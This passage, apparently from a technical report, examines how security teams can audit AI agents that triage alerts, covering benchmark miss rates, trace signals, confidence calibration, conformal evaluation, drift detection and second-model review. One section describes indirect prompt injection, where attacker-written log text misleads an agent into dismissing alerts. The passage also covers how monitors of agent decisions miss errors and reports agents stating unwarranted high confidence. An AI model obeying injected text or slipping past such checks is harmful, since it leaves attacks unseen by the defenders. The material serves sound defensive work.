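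A SOC could also narrow the flagged set by checking what else happened on the same machine. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked alerts by simple features such as how many other alerts the same machine had raised around that time, and of how many different kinds. Across eight datasets, a combination of five such features ranked a randomly chosen attack alert above a randomly chosen harmless one about 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the severity level alone. The method needs no training data and takes almost no computing power to run.

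Suppose this method ranks an alert near the top because the same machine has raised forty others in the past hour. If the agent dismisses that alert because it found no records, it probably searched badly, and a person should review the dismissal first. Using the ranking and the agent together still needs its own test, and it would do little for an attack that raises a single quiet alert.

### Other signs in the trace

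An agent can also retrieve records and not use them. *SIR-Bench* calls one version of this "alert parroting", where the agent restates the alert without discovering any new evidence. Software can check for this by listing the addresses, times, accounts and file names in the agent's explanation and removing those that were already in the alert. If nothing is left, the explanation contains no sign of an investigation. However, an agent can pass this check by copying an irrelevant address from a search result.

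*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* offers more candidates. Apart from its alert-triage test, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues gave 11 models 229 questions about 25 security incidents and sorted the failures by cause. Several causes leave a visible mark in the record:

- The agent runs the same command, or nearly the same one, again and again.
- Its commands fail because the syntax or a parameter is wrong.
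- It gives up after a few failed attempts.
- It uses all its permitted steps without reaching an answer.
- An early step fails, and later answers depend on it.

A failed early step is easy to overlook. If an agent fails to extract a suspicious file from captured network traffic, for example, its later statements about that file have no basis, even if they sound reasonable. A reviewer should trace a conclusion back to the first step it relies on and check that this step worked.

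These signs are becoming less common as models improve. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered 19.2% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on 0.4%, ran out of steps on 3.9% and answered 14.9% wrongly. GPT-5 failed less than half as often as GPT-4o, but 77% of its failures were wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. A wrong answer at the end of a tidy investigation is harder to find than an investigation that stopped halfway. Triggers based on visible struggle will therefore catch a smaller share of a newer model's errors, and a SOC should measure that share again whenever the vendor changes the model.

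### How far the results carry

The miss rates in ALERT-BENCH are for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, 18 months before the study appeared. They also mostly cover reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker looks for a way in. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from guessing directory names on a web server and 94 from scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses. The other five alerts are too few to support a miss rate for other kinds of attack, such as the use of a stolen account.

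Those 220 reconnaissance alerts all came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and neither rule raised a harmless alert in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 of the 225 attacks with no false alarms, far better than any of the five methods. Nobody could have known that without seeing the labels, and on a busy public website the same rules would also fire on broken links. But because neither rule raised a harmless alert in the sample, the benchmark barely tests whether a method can tell attacks from harmless events that trigger the same rule, which is much of an analyst's daily work.

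Alerts in a live SOC come from a different mix of sources than those in ALERT-BENCH. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that in one SOC, 80% of the alerts that needed further investigation came from cloud infrastructure, 12% from the company's Windows machines and 8% from security services for clients. The base rate also differs, at 18% in ALERT-BENCH compared with about 0.01% for successful attacks in the supercomputing centre's logs.

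Miss rates were very different in other evaluations from 2026. In the alert-triage test by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 missed 3 of 55 attack alerts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed 1. These models were newer than those in ALERT-BENCH, but the task was also easier in one respect, because each agent received a file of captured network traffic that contained the relevant evidence. Agents in ALERT-BENCH had to find the evidence first. Since both the models and the task differed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

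A newer model can still wrongly close alerts even when it has the evidence. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network and gave each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, to two of Google's Gemini models. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, Gemini 4 closed 21 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31. Canale had included harmless activity that resembled the attacks, which probably made the task harder than recognising a scan. The work has a single author, and those counts come from one simulated two-day run.

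Canale also counted whole attacks, which matters more to a SOC than counting alerts. The detection software had raised at least one alert for 39 attacks. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of them, and flash-lite did so for 17. No answer cited an event that was missing from the model's input, so invented evidence was not the cause. An auditor who only checks that the cited events exist would have passed all of those dismissals.

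Studies that use real SOC data are closer to practice but report less about misses. Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from production SOCs and report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. Their results table doesn't include a miss rate. They say they computed the false-positive rate on "non-actionable predictions". Taken literally, that would measure wrong dismissals rather than false alarms. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor.

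*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that analysts used on real alerts as they arrived. Analysts chose whether to use it and on which alerts, so its record on those alerts may not match its record on the whole queue. The paper also notes that there is little documentation of how vendors' agents work beyond marketing material. A SOC that wants to know its own agent's miss rate will probably have to measure it.

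### Hostile text in the evidence

Attackers can write some of the evidence an agent reads, including phishing emails and the text from outsiders that many log entries store. When an agent retrieves this text, it becomes part of the model's input and may influence the verdict, a problem known as indirect prompt injection. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found in experiments that such text swayed a model's summaries of logs more easily than its verdicts.

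That is a reason to be careful with agents that work in stages. In the workflow by Eilertsen and colleagues, one model call summarises the evidence, and the call that gives the verdict receives only the summary. If hostile text distorts the summary, the final call cannot detect it. A reviewer of such a system has to check the raw records, because the verdict will be consistent with the distorted summary.

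Text that orders a model to call an alert harmless is fairly easy for a reviewer to spot, and Canale found that it rarely worked. False explanations that looked like ordinary business were a bigger problem. Instructing the model to treat every field as untrusted data didn't prevent this, because a false explanation is still data that the model has to weigh.

A dismissal of this kind looks well reasoned in the record because it cites a real log entry that does contain the claim. The claim's source reveals the problem, so the reviewer should list each fact that made the activity seem harmless and check who could have written it. If the only evidence that someone approved an action is a comment from the account under suspicion, the claim is unsupported. A matching entry in the company's change records would support it, as long as that account can't edit them.

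Software can prepare this check by labelling each field in the decision record by who controls it. The SOC's own systems write some fields, such as the time a server received a request, while outsiders can write others. A dismissal is a good candidate for review if all the evidence in its favour comes from fields that outsiders can write. The reviewer can also rerun the decision without the suspect text to see whether the dismissal depended on it. Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem, because it may read the same text.

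The simplest way to limit the harm from hostile text is to narrow the agent's permissions. If an agent can only read logs and close alerts, hostile text can make it wrongly dismiss an alert but can't make it disable an account or change a firewall. The system can also require confirmation from a source that outsiders can't write to before it accepts that an activity was authorised.

Another option is to decide, before the model reads anything, which alerts it may close. Canale tested a pipeline in which fixed software gives each alert a risk score and sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. The model can close the others only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 attacks, and 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and missed none, but it missed four in three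 new simulated periods.

Canale then had a simulated attacker write misleading text for seven of the attacks that depended on the model. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but both attacks had raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach, so analysts would still have seen them. Seven cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they illustrate why it helps to draw alerts from several independent logs, since an attacker who controls the text in one may be unable to influence the others.

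The risk score mattered more than the confidence requirement. Small models that Canale trained for the same job output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so they always met the requirement, and one version missed 15 of the 25 attacks it decided on. A SOC should check how much its agent's confidence scores vary before relying on them. If they barely vary, a threshold will block either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

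## How can software flag unusual decisions?

Software can flag a weak dismissal by checking the agent's searches, for example when every search came back empty. It can also flag decisions without using the searches, by looking for low confidence, measuring how much an alert differs from past ones, tracking the tool's daily totals, or comparing a verdict with earlier verdicts on the same detection rule.

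### Confidence and calibration

The simplest flag marks every decision with a confidence below some threshold. Whether it finds errors depends on how the tool's confidence relates to its accuracy. A tool is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 dismissals with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration as

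$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C,$$

where $C$ is the confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a tool is from this ideal. An auditor sorts decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions. Suppose a tool makes 100 dismissals at a confidence of 0.95, of which 85 are correct, and 100 at 0.70, of which 75 are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each decision's confidence and its outcome $Z$, without any bins. Lower values are better for both measures, and both require reference labels.

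ECE and the Brier score can both be badly misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose the tool that dismisses every alert on the invented day always gives a confidence of 0.999. That matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero and its Brier score is about 0.001. But it gives missed attacks the same confidence as harmless alerts, so its confidence can't be used to tell them apart.

A flag needs discrimination, meaning that wrong decisions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. An auditor can measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A vendor can often improve calibration by rescaling the scores, for example by turning every 0.95 into 0.85. The scores then match the tool's actual accuracy more closely, but the decisions stay in the same order, so the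 same dismissals still have the lowest confidence.

### The confidence that language models report

A triage agent often writes its confidence as a number in its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such numbers are by giving 15 language models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. For each question, the model chose one of four answers and gave a probability that its choice was right.

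Guessing at random and always reporting 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two models that Canale tested on triage, did worst at 0.367. Nearly all its reported probabilities were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%, so thresholds of 40% and 70% would flag almost the same answers.

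Moore (2026) reports in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on easy ones. If triage follows the same pattern, a tool's reported confidence will be least reliable on difficult alerts, where a SOC would most want a flag.

Smaller models can be even worse at stating how confident they are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The probabilities the models assigned to possible next tokens separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence did.

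The problem may lie partly in how models produce the confidence they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind the reported confidence. Adjusting the output to match the accuracy signal reduced the calibration error. A SOC that rents an agent from a vendor usually can't read internal signals, so it has only the confidence reported in the answer.

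None of these experiments used security alerts. A SOC can test a confidence flag itself on a few hundred expert-labelled dismissals, including as many known misses as it can find. If the wrong dismissals have about the same confidence as the correct ones, the flag is no better than picking dismissals at random.

### Conformal evaluation step by step

Conformal evaluation measures how unusual a new case is compared with past cases of the class the tool assigned to it. It needs a set of past cases with known labels, called a calibration set, and a nonconformity score, which rises as a case looks less typical of its class.

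Take an invented classifier made of 500 decision trees that vote on each alert. It dismisses a new alert, and the software checks that dismissal as follows:

1. It calculates the nonconformity score. For a classifier like this, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, suggest the share of trees that disagree with the verdict. Here 140 of the 500 trees voted to escalate, so the score is 0.28.
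2. It compares the score with those of the calibration set. This contains 999 past alerts that experts confirmed as harmless and that the classifier didn't see in training. Four of them scored 0.28 or higher.
3. It calculates a p-value, the share of cases at least as strange as the new one, with the new case included in the count:

$$p = \frac{4 + 1}{999 + 1} = 0.005.$$

4. It compares the p-value with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the alert goes into quarantine, which here means that the software holds it for a person instead of closing it.

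Barbero and colleagues do not add one to the numerator and denominator, which gives 4/999, or about 0.004. The difference is trivial here, but if no calibration case is as strange as the new one, their formula gives a p-value of zero, even with only ten calibration cases.

A p-value of 0.005 means that about one harmless alert in 200 looks at least this strange. It is not the probability that the dismissal is right or wrong. If new harmless alerts resemble those in the calibration set, software with a threshold of 0.01 will quarantine about 1% of them. On the hypothetical day of 10,000 alerts, that would be roughly 100 harmless alerts, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

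The calibration set also has to be large enough, because the lowest possible p-value with $n$ cases is $1/(n+1)$. If a SOC has only 50 confirmed attacks to compare escalations with, the p-value can't go below about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.01 would never flag an escalation.

How to apply the method to a language-model agent is less clear, because the agent has no trees that vote. The SOC could calculate the nonconformity score from the agent's reported confidence, but any flaw in that confidence would also affect the score. If the agent always reports 0.9, every case gets the same score, every p-value is 1, and the software never flags anything.

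### Transcend and Transcendent

Security researchers first used conformal evaluation in malware detection, where classifiers go out of date quickly because malware authors change their programs to avoid detection and legitimate software changes too. Researchers call this concept drift. Barbero and colleagues note that the term strictly covers only a change in how a program's features relate to whether it is malicious. Security researchers also use it when certain features become more common or when the proportion of programs that are malicious changes.

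*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced a system that rejects a classifier's verdict when the p-value is too low. It used every training example as a calibration case, which meant retraining the classifier once per example. Barbero and colleagues later estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on the data they used. They also found that the original test had made changed apps easier to spot, because it simulated drift by merging two collections of Android apps whose old and new malware differed far more than they do in natural drift.

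Barbero and colleagues' system, Transcendent, includes two versions that need less computation. The inductive version sets aside part of the training data once as a calibration set and took 11.5 processor hours. The cross-conformal version divides the data into ten parts, uses each in turn as the calibration set, and decides by majority vote whether to accept the verdict.

The researchers evaluated the system using 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained the classifier and set the thresholds on apps from 2014, then tested the system on apps from the next 48 months without retraining. They chose the thresholds that gave the best results on accepted verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision with the share of malware detected and runs from 0 to 1.

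| Version | F1 with no rejection | F1 on accepted apps | F1 on quarantined apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |

When the researchers used the classifier's own probabilities to decide what to reject, instead of comparing apps with past cases, F1 on accepted apps was much lower, at 0.388 and 0.532. The system quarantined about 26 apps a day on average, fewer than the 80 that an average company could label by hand, according to an estimate the researchers cite. The quarantine rate rose over the years, and the researchers recommend treating such a rise as a sign that the classifier is getting worse.

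The F1 score of zero in the last column means the classifier would have detected none of the quarantined malware, which is an impressive result for the quarantine. But F1 ignores harmless apps that the classifier correctly calls harmless, so the zero doesn't show how many of those were quarantined needlessly. Barbero and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret it as proof that the classifier would have misjudged every quarantined app.

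### Later tests of the method

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) is the most thorough retest so far. Cavallaro also worked on both earlier systems. The researchers compared 16 combinations of classifier and uncertainty score, four of them versions of Transcendent, on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Each month, they retrained the classifiers with labels for 400 apps that the software had picked as uncertain.

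The results confirm part of the original claim. Withholding uncertain verdicts raised F1 on the remaining apps by 6 to 7 percentage points for all four versions of Transcendent. It lowered F1 for nine of the other 12 combinations because the software withheld correct malware detections faster than it removed errors. The best F1 on the remaining apps was 45.4%, compared with 95% in the earlier study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer apps were much harder to classify and Herzog and colleagues set thresholds by workload instead of using labels.

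Herzog and colleagues also measured the share of each month's errors that analysts would find if they reviewed that month's 400 most uncertain apps, which is closer to what an auditor needs. A random batch of 400 would contain 11.7% of the errors on average. Transcendent's batches contained 25% to 27%, and the best of the 16 combinations reached 30.6%. The flagged batches contained more than twice as many errors as a random batch would, but they missed at least two thirds of the month's errors.

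Transcendent's ranking also got worse faster than the plain classifier's. For one neural network, the probability that a wrong verdict ranked as more uncertain than a correct one fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six. With Transcendent added, it fell from 0.71 to about 0.60 over the same period. This is possibly because Transcendent compares new apps with a set of older ones, so its comparisons become less relevant as apps change, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

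Workload can be hard to control too. Each month, Herzog and colleagues set a threshold that would have flagged 400 apps a month over the previous six months. Most of the scores flagged somewhat fewer apps than planned, but one flagged 23.6% of incoming apps, about twice the target. A SOC that sets a threshold to match its staffing should expect to adjust it.

Another approach is to train a classifier to learn when to withhold a verdict. *DRMD* (2025) reports that this kind of rejection gave an average improvement of 14.5 points over earlier systems, but results varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of almost 13 points. In the comparison by Herzog and colleagues, DRMD had the highest F1 before any rejection (43.5%), but withholding its most uncertain verdicts raised that by only 0.1 points.

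There is less evidence from intrusion detection, which is closer to a SOC's work. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal evaluation to traffic from ten smart devices in a laboratory, and the system retrained its classifier when too many verdicts looked unreliable. Accuracy was nearly perfect, but the researchers say the conformal method only matched the classifier on this data, so the test left little room for improvement. The attacks were mostly floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a device, which look very different from normal use. An intruder who quietly reads files with a stolen password would be a much harder test.

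### Detecting a change across many decisions

A single decision can look ordinary even when the tool's overall behavior has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and notes that abrupt drift is the easiest to detect. Some detectors track the error rate, which requires prompt reference labels. SOCs rarely have those, so the examples here track the dismissal rate, which software can calculate immediately.

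A control chart plots a figure over time and marks the limits of its usual variation. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 alerts a day and usually dismisses 90% of them. If each alert has an independent 90% chance of dismissal, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.95 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Limits at three standard deviations are about 87.2% and 92.8%. The tool's dismissal rate would fall outside them by chance about once a year. If a vendor's update makes the tool dismiss 96% of alerts on Tuesday, the chart will show it by Tuesday night.

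Real alerts aren't independent. A single intrusion can set off many similar alerts, as the one at the supercomputing centre did, and a tool would probably treat most of them the same way. Limits from the formula are therefore too narrow for many SOCs. Limits based on the variation between past days are better, with separate ones for weekends if the workload differs.

The chart's main weakness is that it tracks only totals. Suppose the tool dismisses five attack alerts that it would normally escalate. Dismissals rise from 900 to 905, or 90.5%, which is well within the limits. If the tool also escalates five more harmless alerts than usual, the total stays at 900 and the chart shows a normal day. The tool could dismiss as many as 28 extra attack alerts before the total crossed the upper limit.

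Separate charts for each detection rule are more sensitive to changes that affect one kind of alert, but they can miss changes when a rule produces few alerts. For a rule with 20 alerts a day and a 90% dismissal rate, the standard deviation is 6.7 percentage points and the upper limit is 110%, so the chart can never flag an excess of dismissals, even if the tool dismisses every alert.

Control charts are also slow to notice small, lasting changes because they judge each day separately. The Page-Hinkley test adds up the deviations instead. To detect a rise, it calculates

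$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (x_i - \bar{x}_i - d)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold $h$. Here $x_i$ is the rate on day $i$, $\bar{x}_i$ is the average up to that day, and $d$ is a small allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Suppose the dismissal rate rises from 90% to 91% and stays there, with $d$ at 0.5 points and $h$ at 5. If the long-run average stays close to 90%, each day adds about 0.5 points, so the alarm comes after about 11 days. On the control chart, a rate of 91% has only a 2% chance of crossing the upper limit on any given day, so detection would take about seven weeks on average.

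ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses for itself how much history to compare. It keeps a window of recent decisions, scored 1 for a dismissal and 0 for an escalation, and tries different ways of dividing the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, it reports a change and discards the older part. With $n_0$ older and $n_1$ newer decisions, a standard form of the limit is

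$$|\bar{x}_0 - \bar{x}_1| > \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}},$$

where a smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms. With $\delta = 0.002$ and 10,000 older decisions, the dismissal rate must change by 9.6 percentage points to be detectable after 1,000 new decisions, but by only 4.2 points after 10,000. Practical versions use a tighter limit, but they still need more data to detect smaller changes.

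Canale's work shows why simple rates are worth watching. He trained a malware classifier on three months of programs and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In later months, the classifier flagged as many as 0.62% of them at the same threshold. The usual measure of how well it ranked malware above harmless files hardly changed, so anyone who watched only that measure would have missed the problem. Canale recommends monitoring how often the classifier raises an alert. Retraining it every month kept the share of harmless files flagged below 0.2% in every month but one.

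The alert rate would have been less useful for detecting missed malware. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the classifier detected 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. If one file in 1,000 is malware, a few extra misses will hardly change the total number of alerts.

The dismissal rate may rise because the model changed, a log source failed, or someone added a badly written detection rule that produces hundreds of harmless alerts. In the last case, dismissing more alerts is correct. To find the cause of a change in the rate, the reviewer should check which rules and model versions account for it before reading individual decisions.

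### Comparing a verdict with earlier ones on the same rule

A detection rule often raises many similar alerts, so a SOC can compare a new verdict with how earlier alerts from that rule turned out. Suppose experts have confirmed that 12 of the last 40 alerts from one rule came from attacks. A dismissed alert from that rule deserves more attention than one from a rule with no confirmed attacks in 500 reviewed alerts. Software can also find earlier alerts that match on other details, such as the program involved and the type of machine, and flag a verdict that differs from most of the verdicts on those alerts.

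The flag is more useful for dismissals than for escalations, because analysts check escalations anyway. If the tool dismisses an alert after analysts confirmed most similar alerts as attacks, they may never look at it unless software flags the inconsistency.

The comparison should use verdicts that experts have reviewed. Otherwise, a tool that has wrongly dismissed the same kind of scan 50 times will appear consistent when it does so again. Old analyst decisions can have the same problem, since a blanket suppression rule appears in the history as hundreds of harmless alerts, though nobody investigated them.

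The SOC also has to decide how similar two alerts must be for the software to compare them. Matching on the detection rule alone is often too broad, because the same scan may be routine on a public web server and alarming on the payroll system. If the software also requires the same machine, account and hour of the day, it may find no earlier cases. A reasonable compromise is to start with close matches and widen the group until it contains enough reviewed alerts, then show the reviewer which group the software used.

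Some inconsistencies have a good explanation. For example, the company may have approved a new administration tool last week. There seems to be little published evidence on how many errors this comparison finds, so a SOC should test it on decisions its analysts have already reviewed before relying on it.

### Rare cases and ordinary-looking attacks

Reviewing rare alerts may be a poor way to find errors, even if those alerts contain more than their share of them. On the invented day, Tool B made 9,794 dismissals, of which 4 were missed attacks. Suppose 5% of the dismissals, about 490, concern rare alerts, and one of the missed attacks is among them. Wrong dismissals are then five times as likely as dismissals in general to concern rare alerts. A reviewer who reads all 490 will find only one of the four missed attacks.

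Most rare events have innocent causes, such as new software or an employee's first trip abroad. Canale measured this with a classifier that decides which files to send to a sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious programs. The classifier sent 0.09% of harmless files to the sandbox when they came from familiar toolchains (the sets of programs developers use to build software), and 29.9% when they came from an unfamiliar one.

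Unfamiliarity clearly made errors more likely in that experiment, since harmless files went to the sandbox more than 300 times as often. But the classifier handled about 70% of the unfamiliar harmless files correctly. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious and the classifier catches nearly all of them, about half of the files in the sandbox will be malicious when the software is familiar, compared with about one in 300 when it is unfamiliar. A flag for strange inputs therefore creates the most work and is least useful just after a company changes its software.

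Conversely, some attacks don't look strange. Herzog and colleagues tested CADE, a method that treats an app as uncertain if it lies far from the typical members of its class. Among the 1% of apps that CADE ranked as most typical, the classifier was wrong 16.8% of the time, compared with its usual error rate of around 8%. A reviewer who started with the strangest apps would have reached those errors last.

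Better thresholds can't help if the data contains no difference to detect. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family with the same recorded features as harmless apps. Its nonconformity score would be low and its p-value high, because the score depends on those features. The only remedy is to record another feature that does differ.

Software that flags unusual decisions can also miss a wrongly dismissed alert about a stolen account. Suppose an intruder logs in at ten in the morning, through a connection in the employee's own city, and opens files that the employee opens every week. If a rule raises an alert, the tool may dismiss it with high confidence, as it correctly dismissed hundreds of similar alerts before, and the day's dismissal rate will barely move. To find such errors, reviewers also have to read some unflagged dismissals.

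## Can a second model catch the first one's errors?

A second language model could read every dismissal for a few cents each, including those that no software flags. A SOC can set up this review in at least four ways. The first model can review its own work, several runs can vote, a challenger can test the verdict against the collected evidence alone, or a separate judge can make the final decision. Tsegai and colleagues tested all four on the same 1,247 alerts, so the results are easy to compare.

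### A model reviewing its own work

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both have the model check its own verdict. This table compares the verdicts before and after the check. Some of the counts were calculated from reported totals and scores.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct verdicts broken | 79 | 132 |
| Missed attacks, before and after | 109, then 115 | 104, then 158 |
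| False alarms, before and after | 8, then 65 | 16, then 69 |

Both methods ended with more missed attacks and more false alarms than they had before the check.

The checks did somewhat better than reversing verdicts at random. Self-Refine started with 117 wrong verdicts and 1,130 correct ones, and its check reversed 14% of the wrong ones and 7% of the correct ones. But there were almost ten times as many correct verdicts to break. Suppose a share $e$ of the first verdicts is wrong, and the check reverses a share $r$ of the wrong verdicts and a share $b$ of the correct ones. It reduces the number of errors only if

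$$r\,e > b\,(1-e).$$

With $e$ at 9.4%, $r$ would have to be nearly ten times $b$, but it was only twice $b$. If the first model improves, $e$ falls and $r$ has to be an even larger multiple of $b$.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved no new records since its first verdict, so both verdicts were based on the same evidence.

A SOC that tests a second model should count the wrong verdicts it corrects separately from the correct verdicts it changes to wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) does this for mathematics questions and finds that similar gains in accuracy can come with different numbers of correct answers changed to wrong ones.

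### Majority votes over repeated runs

Self-Consistency, which takes the majority verdict of three investigations, missed six more attacks than a single ReAct investigation. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers set the model to vary its output more for Self-Consistency.

Voting works well when a model's wrong answers scatter, since the correct answer can then win with only a few votes. Triage has just two verdicts, so all the wrong runs on an alert agree with each other. If a single run has a probability $q$ of escalating a particular attack alert, and the runs are independent, the majority of three escalates it with probability

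$$3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

At $q = 0.8$, voting raises the chance of catching the attack to 90%. At $q = 0.3$, it lowers the chance to 22%. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but makes habitual ones more likely. A SOC could instead escalate an alert if any of the three runs escalates it. At $q = 0.3$, this would catch the attack 66% of the time but add false alarms.

Models can repeat the same mistake even when they have many answers to choose from. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model eight times per problem, with written reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. On questions with ten options, the chance of a match rose from about 60% to about 76%. Weighting votes by confidence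 didn't help, and none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test beat a plain majority vote after a correction for multiple comparisons.

A security operations center (SOC) could send a case to human review when the model's repeated answers disagree, but this would miss errors that the model makes every time. Althoubi cites an earlier experiment on a detector that looks for such disagreement. The detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied between runs, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.46 on errors that the model repeated in all fifteen runs.

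### Disagreement between methods

Different ways of investigating disagree more usefully than repeated runs of one method. Tsegai and colleagues report how often their five methods agreed on an alert:

| Verdicts | Attack-related alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All five escalate | 32 | 0 |
| The methods disagree | 167 | 143 |
| All five dismiss | 26 | 879 |

If a SOC ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them escalated, it would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 11.6%. It would also escalate 14% of harmless alerts, or about 1,400 false alarms on the invented day of 10,000 alerts.

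When all five methods dismiss an alert, that is decent evidence that it is harmless. Only 2.9% of the alerts they all dismissed were attack-related, compared with 18% of the whole sample. But the methods, which all used the same model and search tools, had trouble with the same kind of activity. The WordPress scan accounted for 20 of the 26 attack alerts that all five missed, but fewer than half of the attack alerts overall.

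### AIDA: a challenger and a judge

AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built after studying these failures, gives the review to separate agents. It has four parts:

- The Strategist chooses the searches and then commits to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with its supporting evidence and a confidence score.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software with no language model, and it records whether each search found records, found nothing or failed.
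- The Adversary receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the thesis or that a particular piece of evidence is missing.
- The Judge weighs the thesis and the objection against the evidence. It either gives the final verdict or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

All of this goes into an append-only ledger, including any thesis that a later round overturns.

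The Judge applies a stricter rule to dismissals than to escalations. It escalates an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity, and dismisses one only if there is evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that found nothing isn't enough by itself. In the tests, AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation.

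One case began with a successful login to an employee's mail account from an address inside the company's network. The Strategist found seven successful logins to that account from the same address within three minutes. It proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins were too fast for a person and looked scripted. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would leave the same pattern. The Judge dismissed the alert, which matched the benchmark's label. Because the Strategist's confidence was high, a check that flagged only low-confidence decisions would have missed its error.

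An auditor should still question the evidence for that dismissal, because the published account includes no search confirming that a mail program made the logins. An intruder with a stolen password and control of a machine inside the network could leave the same seven entries. The Judge closed the alert because it classified the login history as complete enough, so how strict the rule is depends on what the Judge accepts as complete.

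### What the second look added

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. The best of the five earlier methods missed 91. AIDA missed 3 of the 220 alerts from web scanning and 4 of the other 5, though five alerts are too few to estimate a rate. It used about 34,000 tokens and 13 seconds per alert, and with GPT-4.1 it cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly $1,090 for the invented day.

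The Judge reversed 31 of the Strategist's theses and was right every time, because the Strategist had proposed escalating a harmless alert in all 31. The reversals cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but didn't recover any missed attacks. The Adversary rated the strength of each objection from 0 to 1 and gave no more than 0.2 in any of the seven cases where AIDA missed an attack.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them in turn and ran each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The counts here are calculated from the reported rates.

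| Version | Missed attacks | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

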